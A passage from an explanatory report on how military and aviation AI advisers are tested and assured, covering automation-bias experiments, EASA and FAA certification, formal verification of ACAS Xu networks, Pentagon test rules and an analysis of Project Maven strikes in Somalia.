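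Workload probably adds to the effects of time pressure. Researchers mainly associate automation bias with multitasking, although Rosbach and colleagues note that it also occurs in people with a single task. Participants in these experiments had only one picture, review or clip to judge at a time, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had to identify an aircraft during a gun battle.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

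In these studies, people coped with wrong advice when they could see the evidence themselves and knew how to read it. The cadets could check a wing against a guide, and the Australians could see the rifle. Of all the findings, this one should carry over best, but it is also the least reassuring for targeting, where the evidence is often a database entry or a pattern of phone calls that the officer can't inspect in the time available.

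The percentages from these experiments transfer poorly to operational use. Ten trials with an unfamiliar algorithm can't reproduce a year of using a system that is nearly always right, and none of the participants had a commander waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures can call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows those procedures is not showing a personal bias, so a test of individual judgement would not detect the problem. The Patriot crews may have been following procedures like these.

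Time pressure can also come from having many cases to get through. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists normally face a pile of specimens rather than a 10-second countdown. The staff preparing for the first day of the war with Iran also had a large workload, and the school at Minab was one target among a thousand. People working this way could in principle spend longer on the doubtful cases, but they get tired, and they have nothing to show them which cases are urgent or important. None of these experiments tested this kind of time pressure.

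Participants also saw every case in the experiment, but in a headquarters, software may already have selected the cases a person sees. Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs them. An officer could then judge every option on the screen perfectly and still never see the best one, and a test of how people respond to recommendations wouldn't detect the omission.

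Evidence from actual operations is scarce and disputed. Press reports on Lavender, the Israeli system that lists suspected fighters, said that some officers approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with aversion among Israeli personnel. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. Aversion and quick approval could also both occur, in different people at different times. Soldiers who distrust a system in a university experiment may come to approve its output quickly after many cases, particularly if their superiors have already decided that its error rate is acceptable.

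### Remedies, and the time they take

The most popular remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice, so that it can't influence their first answer. Haduong and Smith cite an experiment in which delaying the advice was enough to reduce its influence on people's judgement. Deciding first may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it, because the cadets, the civilians and the hotel-review workers all gave their own answer first, and some of them still switched from right answers to wrong ones.

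Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also has a drawback. When the pathologists' initial estimates were wrong and the AI was wrong in the same direction by a similar amount, they gave its advice more weight than when it was far from their own view (0.60 against 0.43 in the statistical model). People who have already made a mistake may take agreement as proof that they were right. A crew that has already concluded that an aircraft is attacking would probably accept software advice more readily if it supported that conclusion.

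Having officers judge a target before they see the recommendation also takes time. If each judgment takes 30 seconds, 1,000 targets add more than eight hours of work. A headquarters could instead ask for this on every twentieth target, which would add 25 minutes and record how often officers and software disagreed when neither had influenced the other. This wouldn't directly improve the reviews of the other 950 targets. But if officers agreed with the software on nearly all of those, and much less often on the 50 they had judged first, a supervisor would know that the 950 reviews weren't independent.

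Forced pauses take less time, since ten seconds on each of 1,000 targets adds up to less than three hours. Haduong and Smith cite research suggesting that slowing down people who rely too much on AI could improve their decisions when time is short. They expect it would have helped the workers in their own study, who finished with 10 seconds to spare. Their expectation seems right for people who are rushing needlessly.

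Johnson's results are a reason not to expect much more than that. At low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. At high stakes, this advantage disappeared. Johnson describes high-stakes participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but the published estimates suggest that extra time made almost no difference to them (the odds ratios of 3.09 and 0.32 multiply to about 1). The experiment also did not assign people more or less time, so those who took longest may have had the hardest cases.

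How people use the pause probably matters more than its length. To check a recommendation, they need evidence it wasn't based on, so the software should use those ten seconds to show them something new, such as a second sensor's picture.

Penalising people for mistakes does little to improve their accuracy. When Haduong and Smith took 80 cents from workers for each wrong answer, the workers spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Armies and airlines have other reasons to hold people responsible, but the threat of blame evidently slows people down without teaching them to recognise bad advice.

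Telling users how well a system has been tested takes a few seconds at most, and it had a large effect on the cadets. How much it helps depends on the statement. In the experiment, the "extensively" tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets who sensibly trusted it more gained nothing. A real label should say what the testing covered. "Tested on 5,000 vehicles in desert" would give a crew in a snow-covered forest a reason for doubt that "extensively tested" would not.

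Training takes hours or years, but it happens before the decision, so it is the only one of these remedies that suits the shortest deadlines. The evidence that it works is indirect. West Point cadets, who are taught about AI, resisted wrong advice well, but their skill at recognising aircraft might explain that. A short course could even backfire. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on its advice more than people with none, and only those with the most background did so less. The survey compared different people at one moment, so it doesn't show how a course would affect any of them.

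The content of the training probably matters more than the amount. The Patriot operators' training had taught them to trust the software. Crews need to see their own system go wrong often enough in training to learn what its mistakes look like. One example is unlikely to be enough. Haduong and Smith's workers practised on one case where the AI was right and one where it was wrong, and many still followed it under time pressure. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can't investigate why the software has classified something as a missile. But the crew could know beforehand that the software sometimes mistakes a descending aircraft for a missile, and have orders to hold fire on such a track unless a second source confirms that it is a missile or the battery itself is under attack.

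Such an order settles the decision before the minute when people judge worst, as the rule on conflicting instructions did for airline pilots after the Überlingen collision. But a crew that waits for confirmation will sometimes wait too long when the missile is real, and a commander has to accept that risk in advance.

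## How is AI assured before it may advise pilots and controllers?

An order to trust or doubt a system is only as good as its author's knowledge of it. Airline pilots can sensibly follow a TCAS command without checking it because engineers and regulators examined the system years earlier. Assurance is the evidence and argument from such an examination, which must show that the system is fit for a stated use. Machine learning makes assurance harder because the usual method assumes that people wrote the software.

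### Why the usual method doesn't fit

For ordinary aviation software, engineers write down everything the program must do, such as warning the crew when another aircraft is 25 seconds away. They then write the code and record which requirement each piece serves. Testers run the program, and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code depends on the design assurance level, which runs from A to E according to the worst a failure could do. At Level A a failure could destroy the aircraft, at Level C it would noticeably reduce safety or add to the crew's work, and at Level E it would not affect safety.

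Regulators rely on this tracing because testing can't show that a very rare failure is rare enough. They want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* per hour, so they would need about three billion hours without a failure to show that it meets this limit.

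A trained model's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers adjusted in training, rather than from code that specifies, for example, when to warn the crew. Nobody can match any one of these numbers to a requirement. Coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, doesn't work either. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

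Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace says that engineers freeze a model after training so that the same input always gives the same output (reported in Evans (2025), *Certifying the Future*). The problem for assurance is that a frozen model also repeats its mistakes, and the engineers may not know which inputs cause them.

### What replaces it

Collins has taken a small example, its Recommended Cruise Level function, through much of the new process. The function suggests the best altitude to a pilot, using a compact neural network instead of a slower conventional calculation.

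Engineers first define the operational design domain, which for a function that recommends cruise altitudes might be ranges of aircraft weight, wind and air temperature. The function should give no advice outside those ranges.

The data must then cover that domain. EASA wants developers to trace where their data came from, check its quality and keep the training and test sets independent. Even a very large data set can lack examples of some conditions, such as heavy aircraft in unusually warm air, and the model may perform poorly in those conditions even if its average score is excellent.

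Next comes evidence that the model generalises, meaning that it works on cases it has not seen. EASA asks for a numerical bound. One simple bound says that, with 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of test cases. A model that gets 50 of 10,000 cases wrong has a test error rate of 0.5%, and the bound on its true rate is about 1.7%. This holds only if the cases are independent, come from the conditions of use and played no part in building the model. (Conformal prediction rests on a similar assumption.)

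Cruise altitude is an easy case because engineers can presumably use the conventional calculation to get the right answer for as many test cases as they want. No such calculation exists for the best response to an enemy attack.

The engineers also have to check the version of the model that will run on the aircraft. They train the model on powerful computers and then convert it for a small onboard processor, perhaps rounding its numbers to save memory. Rounding could change a close decision from one altitude to another. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can confirm that the converted model matches the trained one only after integrating it into the wider system, and that they must reassess the evidence if the processor later changes.

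Once the system is in service, its operator has to watch for a decline in performance. A model trained on one fleet's engines may do worse as those engines age. EASA does not allow the model to learn by itself in flight. Engineers retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change. How much of the evidence they must then produce again is still unsettled, and Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby calls safe updating "the next big question".

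EASA calls the part of AI assurance that covers data and training "learning assurance". Its research project MLEAP looked for practical methods, covering representative data, generalisation and robustness (EASA, 2024). Evidence from learning assurance supports statistical statements about how often a model is wrong, but it doesn't replace line-by-line code tracing, which sometimes lets an engineer show that a certain mistake can't occur.

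### EASA's levels and its proposed rules

EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship with the human user into four levels, and divides three of them further.

| Level | What the AI does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Sorting archived weather data |
| 1A | Assists a person with information | Marking other aircraft in a camera picture |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Suggesting a cruise altitude |
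| 2A, 2B | Decides or acts under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) | Retuning a radio while the pilot supervises |
| 3A | Decides and acts, though a person can override it | Flying a drone that a distant supervisor can stop |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Flying a drone without a supervisor |

Software that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person is usually at EASA's Level 1B. The levels describe how much authority the software has. Software with no authority can still cause an accident if pilots follow a wrong recommendation, so EASA also considers how serious a failure could be.

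For now, EASA limits how serious the consequences of a machine-learned part's failure may be. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it as initially accepting only applications with no machine-learned parts at design assurance Level A or B. Manufacturers normally build collision-avoidance software to Level B, so this limit would exclude a neural network that issued TCAS-style commands. An applicant also cannot claim a lower level for the network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

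In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, the specifications it proposes in response to the EU's AI Act. The Act took effect in stages from August 2024 and sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Most aviation products don't have to meet these requirements directly. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. (The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.)

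The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* lists reinforcement learning and generative AI among later extensions. So the first set of specifications would not cover a cockpit adviser that used a language model, even if it gave only modest advice.

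A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control. EASA had not published it by 10 September and was still preparing its replies to comments on the first proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Until the rules are final, EASA handles each application individually, using special conditions based on its concept papers.

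Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve more independent systems much later, with none at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B until 2050. He was describing EASA's 2023 roadmap, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes any rule that could be read as giving AI operational authority in safety-critical work.

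### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators usually leave the engineering detail to industry standards. Since 2019, a joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE has been developing one for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. It sets out steps for defining a model's requirements, managing its data, training and checking the model, and integrating it into conventional hardware and software.

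The first issue of the SAE International and EUROCAE standard will apply only to models trained by supervised learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C or its equivalents in air traffic control, according to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but missed that date. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

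The first issue of the standard does not cover human factors. This is a large omission for an AI adviser, because a manufacturer could meet every objective in the standard and still have a display that users misread or obey too readily. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors, also due at the end of 2026. EASA's framework covers the subject, and EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

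### The FAA's approach

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has started from individual products instead of a general framework. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with simple, low-risk functions. If a project needs a new kind of evidence, the FAA and the applicant agree on it in an "issue paper".

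Collins chose its cruise-level function to test this route. The company described the network, the training data and the test results, and after more than a year the FAA approved an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations. Darren Cofer, one of the three engineers who describe the case in *Finding Common Ground*, works for Collins, but the agreement is a matter of record.

The function that recommends a cruise altitude counts as Level D, where failures have only minor effects, because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. That reasoning is sound for cruise altitude, since a poor suggestion mostly wastes fuel and a controller has to clear the climb. It would be much weaker if the pilot had to follow the recommendation within seconds. If the low level depends on users catching errors, the applicant should have to show that they do, because the experiments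 on time pressure give little reason to assume it.

The FAA also thinks the draft of ED-324 has too much on how developers should build a model and too little on how to evaluate the finished one. In meetings with industry, it has listed properties it wants applicants to measure, including the model's expected error, the confidence in that estimate, how much small changes in the input affect the output, and whether the data cover every valid input. It is reasonable to check both the process and the finished model, since a careful process can produce a poor model, and a model may test well despite gaps that a careful process would have found. Manufacturers fear they will have to satisfy each regulator separately and pay for the work twice.

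### Proving a property of a neural network

For some small networks, engineers can use formal verification, which gives stronger evidence than statistics. It proves mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody tested.

The best-known examples are neural networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. An early design stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks, which take up only a few megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

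In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues tested, among other properties, that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching almost head-on, and both aircraft are flying above certain speeds.

To prove this, a solver searches for a violation, an input in that range for which "clear of conflict" wins. Each of a network's 300 neurons computes max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the values it receives. A neuron is therefore either off, outputting 0, or on, outputting *z*. Once it is settled which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can quickly determine whether they allow a violation.

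A tiny network shows the procedure. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let

score = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

The property to prove is that the score never exceeds 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so a rough upper bound on the score is 2, which is too high to prove the property. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, the second neuron is off and the score is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is below 0, the first neuron is off and the score is −*x*, which is also at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so it is proved. If the limit were 0.9, the first case would give a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.95.

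A network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Solvers avoid checking most of them by working out that many neurons must stay on or stay off throughout the range, and by discarding whole groups of combinations. Katz and colleagues proved the property above for 42 of the 45 networks and didn't test it on the other three.

A counterexample can be more useful than a proof because it gives engineers an exact situation to examine. Slides by Cofer (2023) describe a check of another collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a successor to the Reluplex solver. The check showed that the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

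The size of network that solvers can handle depends heavily on the property being checked. They can check control networks with hundreds or a few thousand neurons over fairly wide ranges of inputs. By 2022, the annual solver competition also included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but only for very small changes to particular pictures, which leave most neurons' states fixed. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons whose state is undecided. Large language models are harder to check because they have far more parameters and, more fundamentally, because nobody can write "this is a sound course of action" as a set of inequalities.

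Even for ACAS Xu, the proof rules out only one absurd answer, whereas a drone's operator wants to know that the aircraft won't collide. The proved property covers speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one aircraft and 960 for the other, so they are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. They are less than a second from colliding, which is too late for a turn to help.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined a collision-avoidance network over whole encounters, with the network giving new advice as the aircraft's positions changed. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. The network was an early research prototype, so the result is not evidence against the ACAS X systems that regulators have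 approved. But it shows that a network can pass many checks on single pieces of advice and still fail to prevent a collision.

A proof about a neural network also leaves out faulty sensors, late pilot responses and, often, rounding errors on the aircraft's processor. Engineers have to cover these separately.

### Handing over to something simpler

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the effects of a complicated function and, if a safety limit is near, hands control to a simpler function that engineers can assure in the ordinary way. Engineers therefore don't need to prove that the complicated function is always right.

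The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the American F-16 fighter works this way, although it monitors the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would take in an emergency recovery, rolling upright and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. If that recovery path is about to touch the ground, the system takes over, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

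The height lost in the pull-up is roughly

*v*² × (1 − cos γ) ÷ [*g* × (*n* − 1)],

where *v* is the speed, γ the dive angle, *g* the acceleration of gravity and *n* the force of the pull in multiples of *g*. At 250 metres a second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 *g* pull-up costs about 470 metres. If the aircraft needs a second to roll upright first, it loses another 180, so the system must act by about 650 metres above the ground.

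An extra second of margin would raise that to about 820 metres and trigger recoveries when pilots were diving on purpose, which might lead them to switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and the system waits until a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so.

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s in 2014 and by the early 2020s credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn, when a spoken warning could not have helped him, and the aircraft dived until the system pulled it out. The record is strong evidence that the system prevents deaths, but it does not give a failure rate because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

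If the monitor, the map and the recovery all work, the aircraft will avoid the mapped ground whatever the pilot does, and the same would be true if a neural network were flying. But the monitor prevents only this kind of collision, and its working isn't evidence that the network flies well or is heading for the right place.

Runtime assurance is harder to apply to an adviser. For the cruise-level function, a monitor could reject any altitude above the aircraft's ceiling and fall back on the conventional calculation. The pilot would get safe advice, perhaps a little later. For a diversion, a monitor could check the runway's length and the fuel, but not whether the database is right about the hospital, so it would let the invented recommendation of Northfield through. Runtime assurance needs a limit that the system can measure and a safe fallback that is still available. AVSI, an industry group,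 asked whether such monitors could work for all machine learning. They probably can't work for advice whose main risk is a false fact.

### Which advisers have approval?

Most public milestones for machine-learned cockpit advisers are agreements or forecasts. In its issue paper for Collins, the FAA approved a way of producing evidence, but not a product for service. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reports that the Swiss company Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for PilotEye, which uses a neural network to spot objects in camera pictures. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year. ACAS Xa has European approval, but its table was not learned from examples.

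Air traffic management has gone further. EUROCONTROL's *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (2021) is a draft safety case for one AI application in this field. In the United States, the FAA has put into operation a much broader tool, SMART, which combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion and recommend changes to schedules and routes. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA introduced SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 of its en-route control centres on 10 November. It is unclear how much of SMART's advice comes from trained models.

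The FAA both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control, so it was judging SMART for its own use. In October, 23 Democratic members of the House transportation committee asked Congress's audit office to review how the FAA had assessed the tool's risks. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, quotes their fear that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive proof that the tool had been properly validated. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace, and asked for a reply by 30 November.

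The FAA says SMART does not send information directly into the air traffic control system, and controllers still keep aircraft apart. A bad recommendation is therefore more likely to cause a delay than a collision. The agency also reports that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes each. These figures measure benefit, and 180 flights is a small sample for judging safety. Even if none of the reroutes had caused a problem, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about one flight in 60.

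## How do armed forces test decision-support AI before and after they field it?

The FAA can find out what happened to each of the 180 flights that SMART helped to reroute. An armed force often can't do the same for its strikes, because a strike may destroy the building and kill the people who knew who was inside. If a commander rejects a proposed target, nobody may ever learn whether it was real. Military testers therefore have few cases with known right answers, and most of those come from targets that somebody chose to hit.

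Testing is difficult for other reasons too. Much of the data is secret, so developers often work with substitutes, as they did in the Air Force's DASH experiments. An enemy who learns which signs the software looks for will change them. The software may change every week, and a language model can answer the same question differently twice in a row. The Pentagon's page on *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become hard for many AI components.

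The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational testing, in which ordinary troops try a system under realistic conditions. Its requirements cover the model alone, the whole system, the system with its users, and the system in service.

### The model on its own

Testers first run the model on examples that were not in its training data and count the right answers. Under the manual, developers train the model on one set of data, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set hidden from the developers. It must not contain any examples from the other three, and it should include unfamiliar cases and faulty inputs. Developers who know the test examples can unintentionally build a model that does well on those examples but on little else.

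A detection score does not measure whether the action that followed was right. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim. Even if his account is true, a test on hidden pictures would have counted the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle there.

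Few accuracy figures for Maven are public. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that the first models were right less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. It takes these figures from The Intercept's account of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and does not explain how accuracy was measured. Those models are also years out of date.

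### The whole system, then its users

A system can give bad advice even when its model is good. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires tests of the model together with the other models, databases and hardware it will work with. As far as anyone has reported, no model misread a picture at Minab, so a test of the image recognition would have found nothing wrong. A useful system test would have been to put an outdated entry in the database and check whether the recommendation reached the officer with a warning. Exercises rarely include such errors because the organisers usually supply clean data.

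For tests with users, the manual lists usability, response time, and whether people can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong. It sets no pass marks. It defines workload as how much work the system can handle, but elsewhere calls for measuring the strain on operators. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), states that surveys are often the only way to assess usability, workload and frustration. But a survey can't show how often users approve bad advice.

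Measuring how often officers catch bad recommendations takes a lot of cases. Suppose 3% of recommendations are bad, and testers want to estimate the share of these that officers catch to within about 10 percentage points. They need roughly 100 bad recommendations, so the officers would have to review about 3,300 in all, which would take 55 hours at one a minute.

Planting more errors would shorten the trial, but officers who meet a bad recommendation every few minutes will check more carefully than they would in service. Airports avoid this problem by occasionally inserting a fictitious weapon into the X-ray images that screeners see during normal work and recording who spots it. A headquarters could do the same in exercises, and perhaps in operations if it could be certain that a planted target would never lead to a real order.

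### Do the rules cover advice, or only weapons?

The American manual covers AI that gives advice. It defines an AI-enabled system as any software or tool that works wholly or partly by AI, and its definition of AI includes making recommendations. Another clause refers to AI that enables "autonomous decision-making", which a programme manager might read as leaving out tools that only advise. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, so it covers Maven's image recognition but not the language model that helps to draft courses of action.

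The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance on the earlier, developmental tests that engineers use to find faults. The Pentagon's better-known directive on autonomy, 3000.09, concerns weapon systems. The UN talks on autonomous weapons use a still narrower definition. Bot Mutiny reports that it covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which excludes Maven.

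Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, including systems that give advice as well as weapons. It requires testing throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for the proper use of AI. It is an internal rule, and a project can comply without publishing any results.

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, and its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for shared arrangements for testing. Neither sets a standard that products must pass. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed, and its announcement contained no test results.

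### Who checks the testers?

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in use or in tests. The office approves the test plans of programmes on its oversight list and reports on them to Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to its staff. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he justified the cuts by saying they would save $300 million a year and that redundant functions made it harder to field systems quickly.

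The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the programmes on its oversight list from 265 to 173, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Part of the drop in programmes came from DOT&E merging some entries. But GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that DOT&E had lost capacity. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that the military could receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

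Maven does not appear in the contents of the latest DOT&E report or on the public oversight list of 30 September 2025. The list covers more than weapons, including Air Force payroll software, air operations centre software, and TITAN, an Army system that processes intelligence for targeting and that Palantir also builds. A programme qualifies if it is expensive enough, attracts strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provides a critical capability in war. Maven seems to meet at least one of these criteria.

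DOT&E has not explained the omission. Maven may have been left out because it was not yet a "program of record", a programme with a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. The deputy defence secretary announced that status for it only in 2026. Alternatively, the office may oversee Maven on a classified list.

Information about this testing has since become harder to find. DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) now opens only with a government access card, and by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. POGO, a watchdog group, points out that the law requires the office to produce an unclassified annual report and publish it online.

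The Pentagon's inspector general audited Project Maven, but according to MeriTalk, the audit examined whether officials had monitored the contracts properly, not whether the software worked. No official test of Maven's recommendations appears to be public.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes guidance on testing AI and develops shared testing tools. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the office under the official in charge of research and engineering. The office can help programmes test well, but it is also responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces, so it cannot replace an office whose only job is to find out whether systems work. DOT&E plans to overhaul the test manuals, so the 2024 rules may not last long.

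### Testing again after an update

A test result belongs to the version that the testers used. Since the spring of 2026, Maven has had dozens of changes after the Minab strike and a new set of language models. The Department of Defense manual requires each programme to define which changes will trigger new tests, but it leaves the triggers to the programme. A workable set might look like this invented one:

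| Change | What could go wrong | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| New screen layout | Users overlook a warning | Timed trial with a dozen users |
| New data feed | Old entries look recent | System test with planted outdated entries |
| Retrained image model | It gets worse at one vehicle type | Hidden pictures, scored by type and terrain |
| New language model | Plans change in ways nobody predicted | Stored planning problems, several runs each, then a user trial |

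Testers need many cases to detect a small decline in performance. Suppose the old version gives valid plans 97% of the time and the new one 95%, which makes invalid plans two thirds more common. If testers give each version a different set of problems, they need about 1,500 problems per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline.

Testers can do better by giving the old and new versions the same problems. If the update spoils 3% of the plans and fixes 1%, about 800 problems are enough to detect the decline. Experts only have to mark the plans that changed, because identical plans keep their old marks. If a tenth of the 800 change, that leaves 80 to mark. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 27 hours, which a small team could fit into a week, compared with 267 hours for all 800.

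Language models reduce this saving because their output can vary between runs. If a tenth of the plans differ between two runs of the same version, testers can't tell whether an update caused a given plan to change. They then have to run each problem several times and compare the share of valid plans, which means more marking. They also have to keep the model's version fixed. If a supplier replaces a hosted model without notice, the advice can change even though the armed force has installed nothing.

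Testers should compare each new version with the one that first passed, as well as with the previous one, because small losses can add up unnoticed. If every weekly update lowers validity by 0.1 percentage points, no single test will detect the change, but after a year the tool's validity will have fallen from 97% to about 92%. Developers also learn a little about the hidden test problems each time testers tell them which ones the tool failed, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

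Once a version is in service, the manual calls for monitoring that detects when incoming data have drifted from the test data, and for a way to return to an earlier version. Both are sensible and can be largely automated. But a drift alarm shows only that the inputs have changed, so someone still has to find out what happened on the ground to know whether the advice was wrong.

### What happened in Somalia

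The only published attempt to do this for Maven comes from outside the military. In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, and The Intercept published Namir Shabibi's analysis of strikes in Somalia. Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase. The method was simple: take the alleged American strikes that Airwars had recorded in the two years before that month and in the two years after, and compare the harm. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

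| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike, from 0.39 to 0.52. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be due to chance. The first period had so few strikes that a gap of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying share had not changed.

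But shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each, and the comparison can't separate their effects from Maven's. The Pentagon also doesn't disclose which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare those with the rest. The Intercept itself says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

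The death counts also depend on which reports are included. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, but it counts only reports that Airwars graded as fair or that the US military had confirmed. The new analysis presumably includes weaker reports too. Those reports would not bias the comparison if reporting was equally good in both periods, but more local coverage after 2017 would make the increase look larger than it was.

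The analysis weakens the claim that AI had already made American strikes safer, because the people making that claim have published no comparable evidence for it. But it does not show that Maven caused civilian deaths. It is also weak evidence about today's Maven, which recommends weapons and helps to write plans, because it concerns earlier software that detected objects in drone video.

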